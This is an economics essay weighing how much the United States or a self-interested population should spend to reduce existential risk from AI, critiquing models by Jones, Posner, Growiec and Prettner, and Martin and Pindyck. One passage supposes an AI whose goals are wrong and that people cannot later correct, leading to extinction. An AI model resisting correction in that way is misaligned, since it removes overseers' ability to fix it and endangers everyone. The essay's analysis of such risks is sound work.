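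But the average for a package weighted towards pandemics is weak evidence about AI research. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives a very rough range of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year for reducing the probability of human extinction by 0.01 per cent. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the reduction would be worth about $240 billion to Americans at the current VSL and a 7 per cent discount rate. Ten years at the bottom of the range would cost $11 billion, far less than the benefit, but a single year at the top would cost more than fourteen times the benefit. The range is too wide to show whether AI safety spending is worthwhile.

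The spending could also increase the risk, a possibility that no break-even figure covers. Research meant to make AI systems more controllable can also make them more useful, and so speed up their development. A government in a hurry to spend $10 billion might back the wrong projects. If there were a 40 per cent chance that the programme raised the risk by 1 in 50,000 and a 60 per cent chance that it lowered the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction would be only 1 in 250,000, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley do not discuss this possibility for AI, although they acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear measures. If the AI spending reliably does some good, it hardly matters how much, so the most important uncertainty is whether it helps at all.

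### If the danger comes early

Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10 per cent risk from AI is about 1 per cent per decade. Ord reached that 10 per cent by combining a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it comes. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers whose aggregate forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. For someone who accepted those dates, an even spread was a tolerable simplification.

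Spreading the risk evenly over time does not suit anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years. If it were certain to arrive this decade and Ord's 20 per cent still applied, the decade's risk would be 20 per cent, about nineteen times the evenly spread figure. Removing the same fraction of the risk would then save about nineteen times as many lives. Discounting would also reduce the value of those lives less, because at 7 per cent a year, preventing a death three years from now is worth 82 per cent as much as preventing one today, compared with 51 per cent for a death ten years from now.

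Shulman and Thornley note that the most dangerous period for AI and for pandemics may be more than a decade away, which would make this decade safer than average. They suggest that better preparation in later decades partly offsets this difference. If the dangerous period for AI comes early, this decade is instead riskier than average, and the benefit of a given proportional cut in AI risk rises sharply.

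Short timelines also leave less time to reduce the risk, however. A research programme planned for ten years will have spent less than a third of its money after three, and some of its results would come too late. Short timelines make each unit of risk reduction more valuable only through discounting, but they increase the amount of risk that can be reduced. For AI, that increase probably outweighs the lost time, since a programme that removes 1 part in 26,000 of a 20 per cent risk already breaks even. Early AI adds nothing to the case for the Nucleic Acid Observatory unless AI makes engineered pandemics more likely.

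### Posner's and Matheny's estimates

In his 2004 book, Posner tried to avoid estimating how well any measure works. His method, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government spends each year on a danger by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, Posner concludes that the government is spending too little.

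In a talk reported in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Posner applied this to a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $7 million each, or $700 trillion in total, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on biodefence research, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000, and Posner thought the true figure was much higher. Reason objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such an attack, and guessed that the total spending implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. But on Posner's valuation, that would require between $100 billion and $1 trillion of protective spending every year, which is hard to believe except near the bottom of the range.

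Like Shulman and Thornley, Posner based his case for more spending on mass death. He concluded that governments neglect asteroids by considering a strike that kills 1.5 billion people, which he priced at $3 quadrillion with no allowance for later generations. Annual spending of $4 million implied a probability of about 1 in 750 million for that strike, when the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000. He also valued the loss from a strike that kills everybody at $600 trillion, half of it an allowance for the unborn, but his conclusion does not depend on that number.

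For AI, the deaths of 5/9 of Americans, at $14.2 million each, would be a loss of $2.6 quadrillion. If the government spent $1 billion a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, the same division would imply an annual probability of 1 in 2.6 million, whereas Ord's 10 per cent a century is about 1 in 950 a year. Parson explains the limits of this kind of comparison. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however large the expected loss. If a cheap measure can eliminate it, the right amount is far below the expected loss. The right amount depends on how much the next dollar reduces the probability, which Posner never estimated. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points is a guess at this quantity. Their guess is disputable, but I prefer it to a formula that obscures the need for an estimate.

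Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) puts most weight on the value of all future human lives when considering asteroid defence, but it also includes a calculation that leaves nearly all of them out. As quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny concluded that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. At $7 million per life, that is the value of preventing about 2,300 to 4,600 deaths a year. Parson gives 1,000 to 10,000 as the expected annual deaths from all asteroid strikes, so Matheny's range is about what counting only living people should produce.

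Counting future generations justifies a far larger budget. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values every present and future life at only $50,000. At that value, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, which would justify spending $750 trillion a year on protection against asteroids, more than nine times the size of the world economy. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against a subtler version of the same mistake, which is to count future lives to show that a measure costs little per life saved, then compare that cost with thresholds that governments designed for present patients. They cite Matheny as an example.

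### Cheaper lives abroad

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria, save a life in poor countries for roughly $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $2.2 million per expected American life saved. If lives worldwide are counted, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents 5 million expected deaths at $80,000 each, which is still about sixteen times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. A cut of 0.5 percentage points lowers the cost to $16,000 per life, still more than bed nets.

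AI spending could be more cost-effective than the package. At $5,000 per life, the charities would save 2 million people with $10 billion, though they probably could not keep finding lives to save at that price on that scale. To match them, the AI programme would need to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. That is about fifty times the reduction needed to pass the American cost-benefit test.

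Age raises the requirement further. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate, counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared. From a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, it concludes, "very naively", that the average person would lose 32.5 years. Malaria mostly kills small children, who would gain about 60 years if saved. Measured in life-years, the AI programme would therefore need to reduce the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. That means removing 7 per cent of an evenly spread risk of 1 per cent, or less than 1 per cent of a risk of 10 per cent.

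A finance ministry that accepted this objection would also have to apply it to almost all domestic safety spending. A department that will pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on an American road could save more than 2,800 people abroad for the same money. Shulman and Thornley claim only that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do, and the low cost of bed nets doesn't refute that. The objection is stronger for an aid ministry or a private donor who values all living people equally and has a fixed sum to give. If such a donor gives no weight to future generations and doubts that $10 billion could lower the risk by 1 in 2,500, bed nets are the better purchase.

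## How much of national income a self-interested population would spend

A cost-benefit test can show that a $10 billion programme is worth funding, but not whether the right sum is $10 billion or $1 trillion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looked for the best total by asking what share of income people would give up to lower the risk from AI if they cared only about their own remaining lives. His average answer is about 8 per cent of GDP a year, some sixty times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. His framework is sound, but the number is too high for the risks he assumes, because one step of the calculation treats ten years of spending as a single year's.

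### The choice between income and safety

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). If it does not, the danger is over and people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

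**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings during the period, and β discounts the later years. Spending more on safety lowers consumption now and raises the chance of living later. At the best level of spending, the two effects of one more dollar are equal:

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V**

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much spending that dollar on safety reduces the risk of death, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. As long as the right side is larger, it is worth spending another dollar on safety.

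Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, *s*, that people should spend:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption per American, that is about 180 years. For a lower bound he supposes that 1 per cent more spending would reduce the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its size, and that the risk is 1 per cent:

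**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

### How spending lowers the risk

The lower bound treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, although both change as spending grows. For his full calculation Jones links them with a function:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)**

The risk with no spending is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, however much people spend. *N* is the number of people contributing, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Each additional sum of the same size removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

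Nobody has any intuition about α, so Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. His baseline sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at one half. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP then reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. A second year's GDP would reduce it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5 per cent.

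The baseline person is 40, expects 40 more years, and faces the danger at the end of ten. By then the remaining life is worth $7.5 million, or about $6.8 million after discounting at 1 per cent a year. On these numbers Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one number at a time:

| What changes | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
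|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Raising ξ to 80 per cent lowers the best share because less money finishes most of the job.

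Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each parameter at random from a wide range. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 per cent, ξ from 0 to 99 per cent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. With no weight on future people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. The best level was also higher in separate runs that gave some weight to future generations.

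These results have not changed since the March 2025 draft. The August slides repeat all of them. Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said that the average was slightly above 8 per cent and that about a third of the runs gave zero.

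### When the best budget is zero

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones expresses this as an approximate rule:

**Spend nothing if ξ × T × WTP < 1**

*T* is the number of years in the period. WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5 per cent of about 120 years, or 0.6 years of income. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that spending is worthwhile. He adds that the best budget would be zero if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, if spending were a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

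But *T* does not belong in this rule, because spending a year's GDP costs the same however long the danger takes to arrive. In the baseline, spending that much eliminates half of a risk that people would pay 0.6 of a year's income to remove, so it buys safety worth 0.3 of a year's income, which is less than it costs. The first dollars do slightly better than the average, but they still return only about 42 cents each.

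The error comes from mixing units. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1 but enters the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life relative to income by a factor of ten. As a result, the baseline spending of 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs more than it is worth. It costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 of a year at Jones's own value of life. If the period is one year long, the units agree and his equation gives baseline spending of zero.

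Correcting the units in the ten-year case has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The 15.8 per cent budget is therefore right for an initial risk of 10 per cent, and the 8.3 per cent budget for 5 per cent. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, people should spend nothing unless the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. About five in six simulations, instead of one in three, would give zero spending. The lower bound of 1.8 per cent becomes 0.18 per cent a year.

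Self-interested people may still have reason to spend money on reducing the risk. Jones chose a 1 per cent risk of death to be cautious, and he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Those figures include disempowerment, so the risk of death alone is lower. Someone who accepts a risk of death near 5 per cent can use Jones's model to defend a budget of about 8 per cent of GDP, but at 1 per cent they would need safety spending to work much better than he assumes.

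### What the money can buy

Jones's assumption about effectiveness is pessimistic, particularly for small budgets. His function implies that the first $100 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 90,000. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower it by about twenty times as much per dollar. In most fields of research, the best projects cost little and come first, but Jones's exponential curve starts with too small an effect per dollar to account for them.

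A break-even calculation does not need the function. The table uses a population of 340 million Americans, Jones's value of $6.8 million for each death prevented at the end of the decade, and $310 billion as 1 per cent of GDP.

| Annual budget for ten years | Part of a 1% risk it must remove | Part of a 5% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | 4% | 0.9% |
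| 1% of GDP | 13% | 3% |
| 8.1% of GDP | more than all of it | 22% |

In his slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP. This figure is easier to defend than his averages because the money need only cut a 1 per cent risk by a twenty-fifth. A sceptic could accept that if the programme does any good.

These results depend much less on the value of life than on how effective the spending is. Replacing $10 million with the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million would lower every fraction in the table by less than a third. Jones's whole range for the value of life, $5 million to $15 million, spans a factor of three, while AI Impacts' range for the cost of a given reduction in extinction risk spans a factor of about 3,000.

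It is unclear what people would be buying. Danial Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so safety spending and AI development are hard to treat as separate choices. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, people would mainly give up income and medical progress for safety, and little of that loss would appear in a research budget.

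Some economists make far more hopeful assumptions than Jones. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during the dangerous final stretch of development. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Gan therefore assumes that two months of one company's services would cut the risk by about a third or more, while Jones assumes that a year of national income would cut it by a quarter. Gan based the scenarios on judgements about risk rather than estimates from data, and the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

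### A danger that may arrive within two years

Jones's ten-year period looked reasonable in early 2025. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much shorter forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to get from automated programming to AI of that kind.

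Timelines this short deserve some suspicion, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress.

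A shorter period raises annual spending more than it raises the total worth spending. On Jones's numbers, preventing a death two years from now is worth about 37 per cent more than preventing one ten years from now, because the person would lose more remaining life and the loss is discounted less. But spending $1 trillion over two years instead of ten raises the annual amount from $100 billion to $500 billion, or about 1.6 per cent of GDP.

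People might not be able to spend that much effectively, because building laboratories and training researchers takes years. Most of the useful spending would have to go to existing resources, such as chips and staff that companies now use for other work. Jones's function doesn't include this limit, because it gives the same reduction in risk for a trillion dollars whether people spend it over two years or ten.

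A powerful AI system might also cause a catastrophe years after its release, and spending in the meantime could still help. The length of Jones's period depends on when the deaths would occur, which may be later than the forecast date for the capability.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show that societies make sacrifices on this scale. The virus killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people limited their activity. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he suggests, a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

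The comparison supports a smaller budget than it first appears to, because the pandemic was short and the 4 per cent is closer to a single payment than an annual one. Scaling it up in proportion to a 1 per cent risk gives about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for a decade, which is substantial but well below Jones's baseline.

The 4 per cent was also not a deliberately chosen price for safety, and Jones sees little sign that it was the best amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that people would have given up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 per cent of them. That figure also comes from the value of a statistical life, so it is not separate evidence that the value applies.

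Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, identifies a deeper difference between the pandemic and AI risk in who benefits from prevention. People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, a country that pays to prevent it protects the whole world and keeps only a small part of the benefit. Lashkari adds that the pandemic had visible deaths and fairly well-defined costs, while the risk from AI is speculative and the right investment is unclear.

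Chevalier proposes asteroids as a closer parallel, because an asteroid could also kill everyone and deflecting it protects every country. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the danger, and that this implies a value of only $0.75 million per American life. At that value, the best AI budget would be zero even in Jones's uncorrected baseline.

Chevalier's estimate probably understates the implied value of a life. She calculates the risk to Americans by adding the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid to the chance that a much smaller one hits the United States, and treats both as if they would kill the whole population. Leaving out the smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still far below official values. But this figure reflects what Congress was willing to fund, while Jones asks what people should be willing to fund given how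 they value their own safety elsewhere. Chevalier accepts this distinction and agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

### Half the deaths at twice the probability

Although Jones writes about extinction throughout, nothing in the selfish version of his model depends on it. The probability δ enters the calculation only as the chance that the person choosing the budget will die. If a catastrophe has probability *q* and kills a fraction *k* of people at random, that chance is:

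**Own risk of death = q × k**

A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone gives each person a 1 per cent risk of death. So does a 2 per cent chance that it kills half of humanity, or a 10 per cent chance that it kills a tenth. If spending reduces each probability by the same proportion, a self-interested person chooses the same budget in all three cases.

For a self-interested person, a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills half of humanity is exactly as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction only if survivors' lives are as good as before. Suppose instead that hunger and disorder take away a fifth of the value of each survivor's remaining life. The person then faces a 1 per cent risk of death and a 1 per cent risk of losing a fifth of that value, which together are as bad as a 1.2 per cent risk of death. They would pay up to a fifth more to remove this danger than to remove a 1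 per cent chance of extinction.

Chevalier and Lashkari both ask whether society should treat extinction as no worse than the sum of individual deaths. The self-interested agent in Jones's model has no reason to treat it as worse, and the same is true of a finance ministry that cares only about people alive today.

### A planner who values an endless future

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a still larger figure by a different method. The paper models a benevolent planner who adds up humanity's discounted wellbeing over all future years, starting when AI takes over the world's main decisions. In one case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI's goals are wrong and everyone dies at once. If that does not happen, there is a further 1 per cent chance that people cannot correct its goals later, and extinction follows after 50 years. The planner can eliminate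 both risks by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year.

Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent. Their lowest figure is 12 per cent, with a discount rate of 5 per cent and economic growth of 5 per cent a year. The share is 25 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent, which they consider possible in an automated economy. These results assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If extra consumption loses value faster than that, as most estimates suggest, the planner would give up almost everything.

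Growiec and Prettner misleadingly describe the two 1 per cent risks as matching the very low estimate of the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Their scenario for LeCun also includes only a 50 per cent chance that such powerful AI arrives and a 1 per cent chance that it then takes over, so the total risk is about 0.01 per cent. The planner's calculation starts after the takeover, when the combined risk is about 2 per cent. By the same reasoning, someone today who held the full low estimate would pay only about 0.1 per cent of consumption a year. For the United States, that is still between $10 billion and $30 billion, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

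The 10 per cent is also the price of complete safety. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's ξ, so their result sets an upper limit on what the planner would pay but cannot show how much any payment would reduce the risk. Their conclusion that underinvestment is "colossal" therefore depends on the spending being effective.

Unlike Jones's agent, the planner also loses an endless future if humanity dies out. In Jones's baseline calibration, the remaining life of an average American is worth 180 years of present consumption. For the planner, immediate extinction is a loss of about 235 years of present consumption in the 12 per cent case and about 690 in the 25 per cent case. Much of the difference comes from fast growth over centuries that nobody now alive would see.

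Stopping the calculation after 40 years, for both benefits and payments, removes nearly all of that future. The share of income the planner would spend then falls from 12 to about 11 per cent in the slow-growth case, and from 25 to about 14 per cent in the fast-growth case. Counting later centuries raises the share considerably if growth is fast and the planner is patient, but even without them the planner would pay more than 10 per cent to remove an immediate 1 per cent risk. Over 40 years, most of the planner's loss is the early death of people already alive, which is the same loss Jones's agent faces.

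## Where pricing small risks fails for a risk to everyone

At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Jones points out that this is more than GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. Nobody on an average income could pay it this year. Jones's model partly avoids the problem because each dollar people give up hurts more than the last, but most cost-benefit analyses simply multiply the risk by the value of a life.

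### What people can afford

Economists measure the VSL on risks near 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives up 2 per cent of a year's consumption for safety loses a few luxuries, but someone who has already given up half must cut back on food or heating to buy more safety, and so will pay less for the next reduction in risk of the same size.

Suppose a person consumes 1 unit this year and gets satisfaction *u*(*c*) = 181 − 1/*c* from being alive, and none if dead. The constant covers the rest of their life, which this year's payment does not affect. At a consumption of 1, satisfaction is 180 and the VSL is about 180 years of consumption, the ratio Jones uses. The most this person would pay to remove a risk *p* is the payment *w* that leaves them as well off as if they had kept both the money and the risk:

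**181 − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − p) × 180, so w = 180p ÷ (1 + 180p)**

For a risk of 0.01 per cent, *w* is 1.8 per cent of the year's consumption, which matches the VSL estimate. For a 0.1 per cent risk it is 15 per cent, slightly below the VSL estimate of 18 per cent. For a 1 per cent risk it is 64 per cent, while the VSL estimate is an impossible 180 per cent. To remove a 10 per cent risk, the person would pay 95 per cent, only about half as much again as for the 1 per cent risk.

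Much of the shortfall comes from making the person pay within one year. If they could pay in ten equal annual instalments, they would give up 15 per cent of consumption each year to remove the 1 per cent risk. That adds up to about one and a half years of consumption, or 85 per cent of what the VSL predicts. A government can spread the cost by borrowing, as *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) notes for the pandemic.

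Hammitt, an economist at Harvard, calculated what a person with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay to lower a 1 per cent risk of dying this year. The amount depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, which measures how quickly the VSL falls as people become poorer. If someone loses half their money, their VSL falls to half its original value with an elasticity of 1, and to an eighth with an elasticity of 3.

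| Risk removed | At a constant $10 million per life | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Most estimates of the elasticity are around 1 or lower, and 3 is at the high end. Hammitt doubts that a household would pay $48,600, because one with a similar income spends $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food. People may limit their spending on safety to a fixed share of income, such as a fifth, or the theory may be right and they would nearly ruin themselves financially to stay alive. In one survey Hammitt cites, people who imagined having a fatal disease valued an increase in their chance of a cure, on average, five times as much as an equal increase in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

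Better evidence is hard to get because people struggle to understand the tiny risks that surveys ask about. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, report that the size of the risk reduction had any effect on what people would pay in fewer than a fifth of 405 VSL studies. They propose asking about risks of a few per cent and then correcting the answers for people's limited budgets. So far they have tried this only on simulated responses.

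Reducing a risk is worth more to someone whose initial risk is high. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, in which a player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, because money is of little use to someone who will probably die anyway. This effect can multiply the VSL by at most one divided by the chance of survival. Someone who thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing them could therefore reasonably pay up to twice the usual price for a small cut in the risk, but at 10 per cent they could pay at most about 11 per cent more than usual.

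The cap on what people can pay matters for AI spending when the aim is to eliminate a risk of 1 per cent or more, but it hardly matters for a measure that removes a small part of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade. In the example above, multiplying by the VSL overstates the value of that reduction by 10 per cent if the person pays within a year, and by 1 per cent if they pay over ten years.

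The cap also depends on asking what people would pay to escape a danger. If they have a right to safety, the relevant sum is the compensation they would demand for accepting the danger, which their income does not limit. For the person in the example, the two sums are almost equal at a risk of 0.01 per cent, but above about 0.55 per cent, no increase in this year's consumption would make up for the risk. Governments ask what people would pay because taxpayers fund public safety programmes. Asking what compensation they would demand is more suitable when a company exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

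### Losses without a limit

In some calculations the value of safety has no upper limit. Economists call this result the dismal theorem, and it comes from Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman started from 22 studies of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and added feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost. He estimated roughly a 5 per cent chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called these numbers "wildly uncertain". Nobody has observed such a world, so past data cannot rule it out. The distribution of outcomes therefore has a *fat tail*, meaning that probabilities fall slowly as outcomes get worse.

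Fat tails can make the expected value of a dollar saved for the future infinite. Suppose that satisfaction from consuming *c* is −1/*c*, and that each further halving of future consumption is half as likely as the one before. When consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to the person who gets it. Each further halving therefore adds twice as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything to leave their successors slightly better off.

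To get a finite answer, Weitzman capped the loss. He used a number similar to the value of a statistical life (VSL), but for civilisation as a whole. It is the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world as we know them. He presumed this number was very large and thought the results would depend heavily on it.

The loss to people now alive already has a ceiling. In a VSL calculation, an AI catastrophe can do no worse than kill them all, and at $10 million each, the deaths of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. Multiplying that by a small probability gives an ordinary sum of money, so a finance ministry that cares only about the living cannot use the dismal theorem to justify unlimited spending. If the ministry also values later generations, the ceiling has to include *F*, the value of the future, which Weitzman's method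 gives no way to measure.

Weitzman's warning about ignoring unlikely disasters applies to AI even with a ceiling on losses. An analyst who leaves out a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies because no data support it leaves out 8 million expected deaths, roughly the reported death toll of Covid-19.

### Several catastrophes and one income

A country that faces several dangers has to pay for protection against all of them from the same income. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless people pay to prevent it. People facing both would give up 40 per cent of their present and future consumption to prevent one. They would give up 60 per cent to prevent both, which is less than twice as much, because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

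If preventing each disaster costs 35 per cent, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But people who have paid for the first would give up only a third of what they have left to prevent the second. That is less than 35 per cent, so they do best to prevent only one of the disasters.

The same thing happens with more realistic numbers. Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The amounts people would pay to eliminate each danger on its own add up to 46 per cent of consumption, but people would pay only 34 per cent to eliminate all seven. The best plan leaves out climate change and earthquakes, even though preventing a climate catastrophe on its own is worth 4.8 per cent of consumption and costs 4 per cent. If people are more averse to risk, the best plan includes climate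 change and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

AI is not on the list, but this problem affects it too if the budget is large enough. If satisfaction falls as in the earlier examples, giving up 8 per cent of consumption for AI safety increases the satisfaction lost with each further dollar by about 18 per cent. Some pandemic measures would then no longer pass. A budget of $100 billion a year increases that loss by less than 1 per cent, so officials can assess a programme of that size on its own.

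Risks of death also have an effect in the other direction, because removing one makes it more valuable to remove another. Suppose AI and a pandemic each have an independent 10 per cent chance of killing a person. Removing either danger raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points, but removing both raises it by 19, more than twice as much, because there is more to gain from surviving AI if the pandemic will not kill you. Jones notes that other extinction risks would enter his model through the discount factor, and that small ones would hardly change the result.

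### How Martin and Pindyck count deaths

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert deaths into lost consumption to compare pandemics with economic slumps. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, in the middle of the published range, and ask what fall in a living person's consumption would be as bad as death. With the same curvature as in the earlier examples, that fall is 87.5 per cent. A pandemic that kills 5 per cent of the population is then as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption.

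Every death adds the same amount to the loss, however many other people die. In the full model, what people would pay to prevent deadly catastrophes depends on the average share of the population that such events kill each year, regardless of whether the deaths come from several moderate pandemics or one event that kills everyone.

In Martin and Pindyck's milder scenario, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4 per cent of people, equivalent to 0.08 per cent a year. People would give up around 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate that risk. About two-fifths of that payment reflects the separate danger of economic slumps, which could leave people poorer and less able to bear further losses. Ord estimates a 10 per cent risk from AI over a century. If that means everyone dies, expected deaths are 0.1 per cent of people a year. Under Martin and Pindyck's formula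 and other assumptions, people would give up about 12 per cent of consumption a year to eliminate this risk.

That figure includes the loss of years that no one alive today would live to see, because people in the model live forever unless a catastrophe kills them. Discounting gives those years little weight, though. Martin and Pindyck also warn that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save large numbers of lives. At the usual VSLs, the lives of all Americans add up to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years.

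They respond by cutting the VSL to two or three times lifetime consumption, and find that people would still pay 4 to 9 per cent of consumption to be free of pandemics. At three times, the figure for AI falls from 12 per cent to about 6. The $3,000 trillion is also less absurd than it looks, because nobody has to pay it. A measure that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth $300 billion on the same valuation, or about 1 per cent of a year's GDP.

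### Deaths together and deaths apart

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts 100 deaths in one disaster the same as 100 deaths in separate accidents. Many people feel that the disaster is worse. If governments gave extra weight to deaths that happen together, the case for spending on AI risk would become stronger without relying on extinction, because a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would also get the extra weight.

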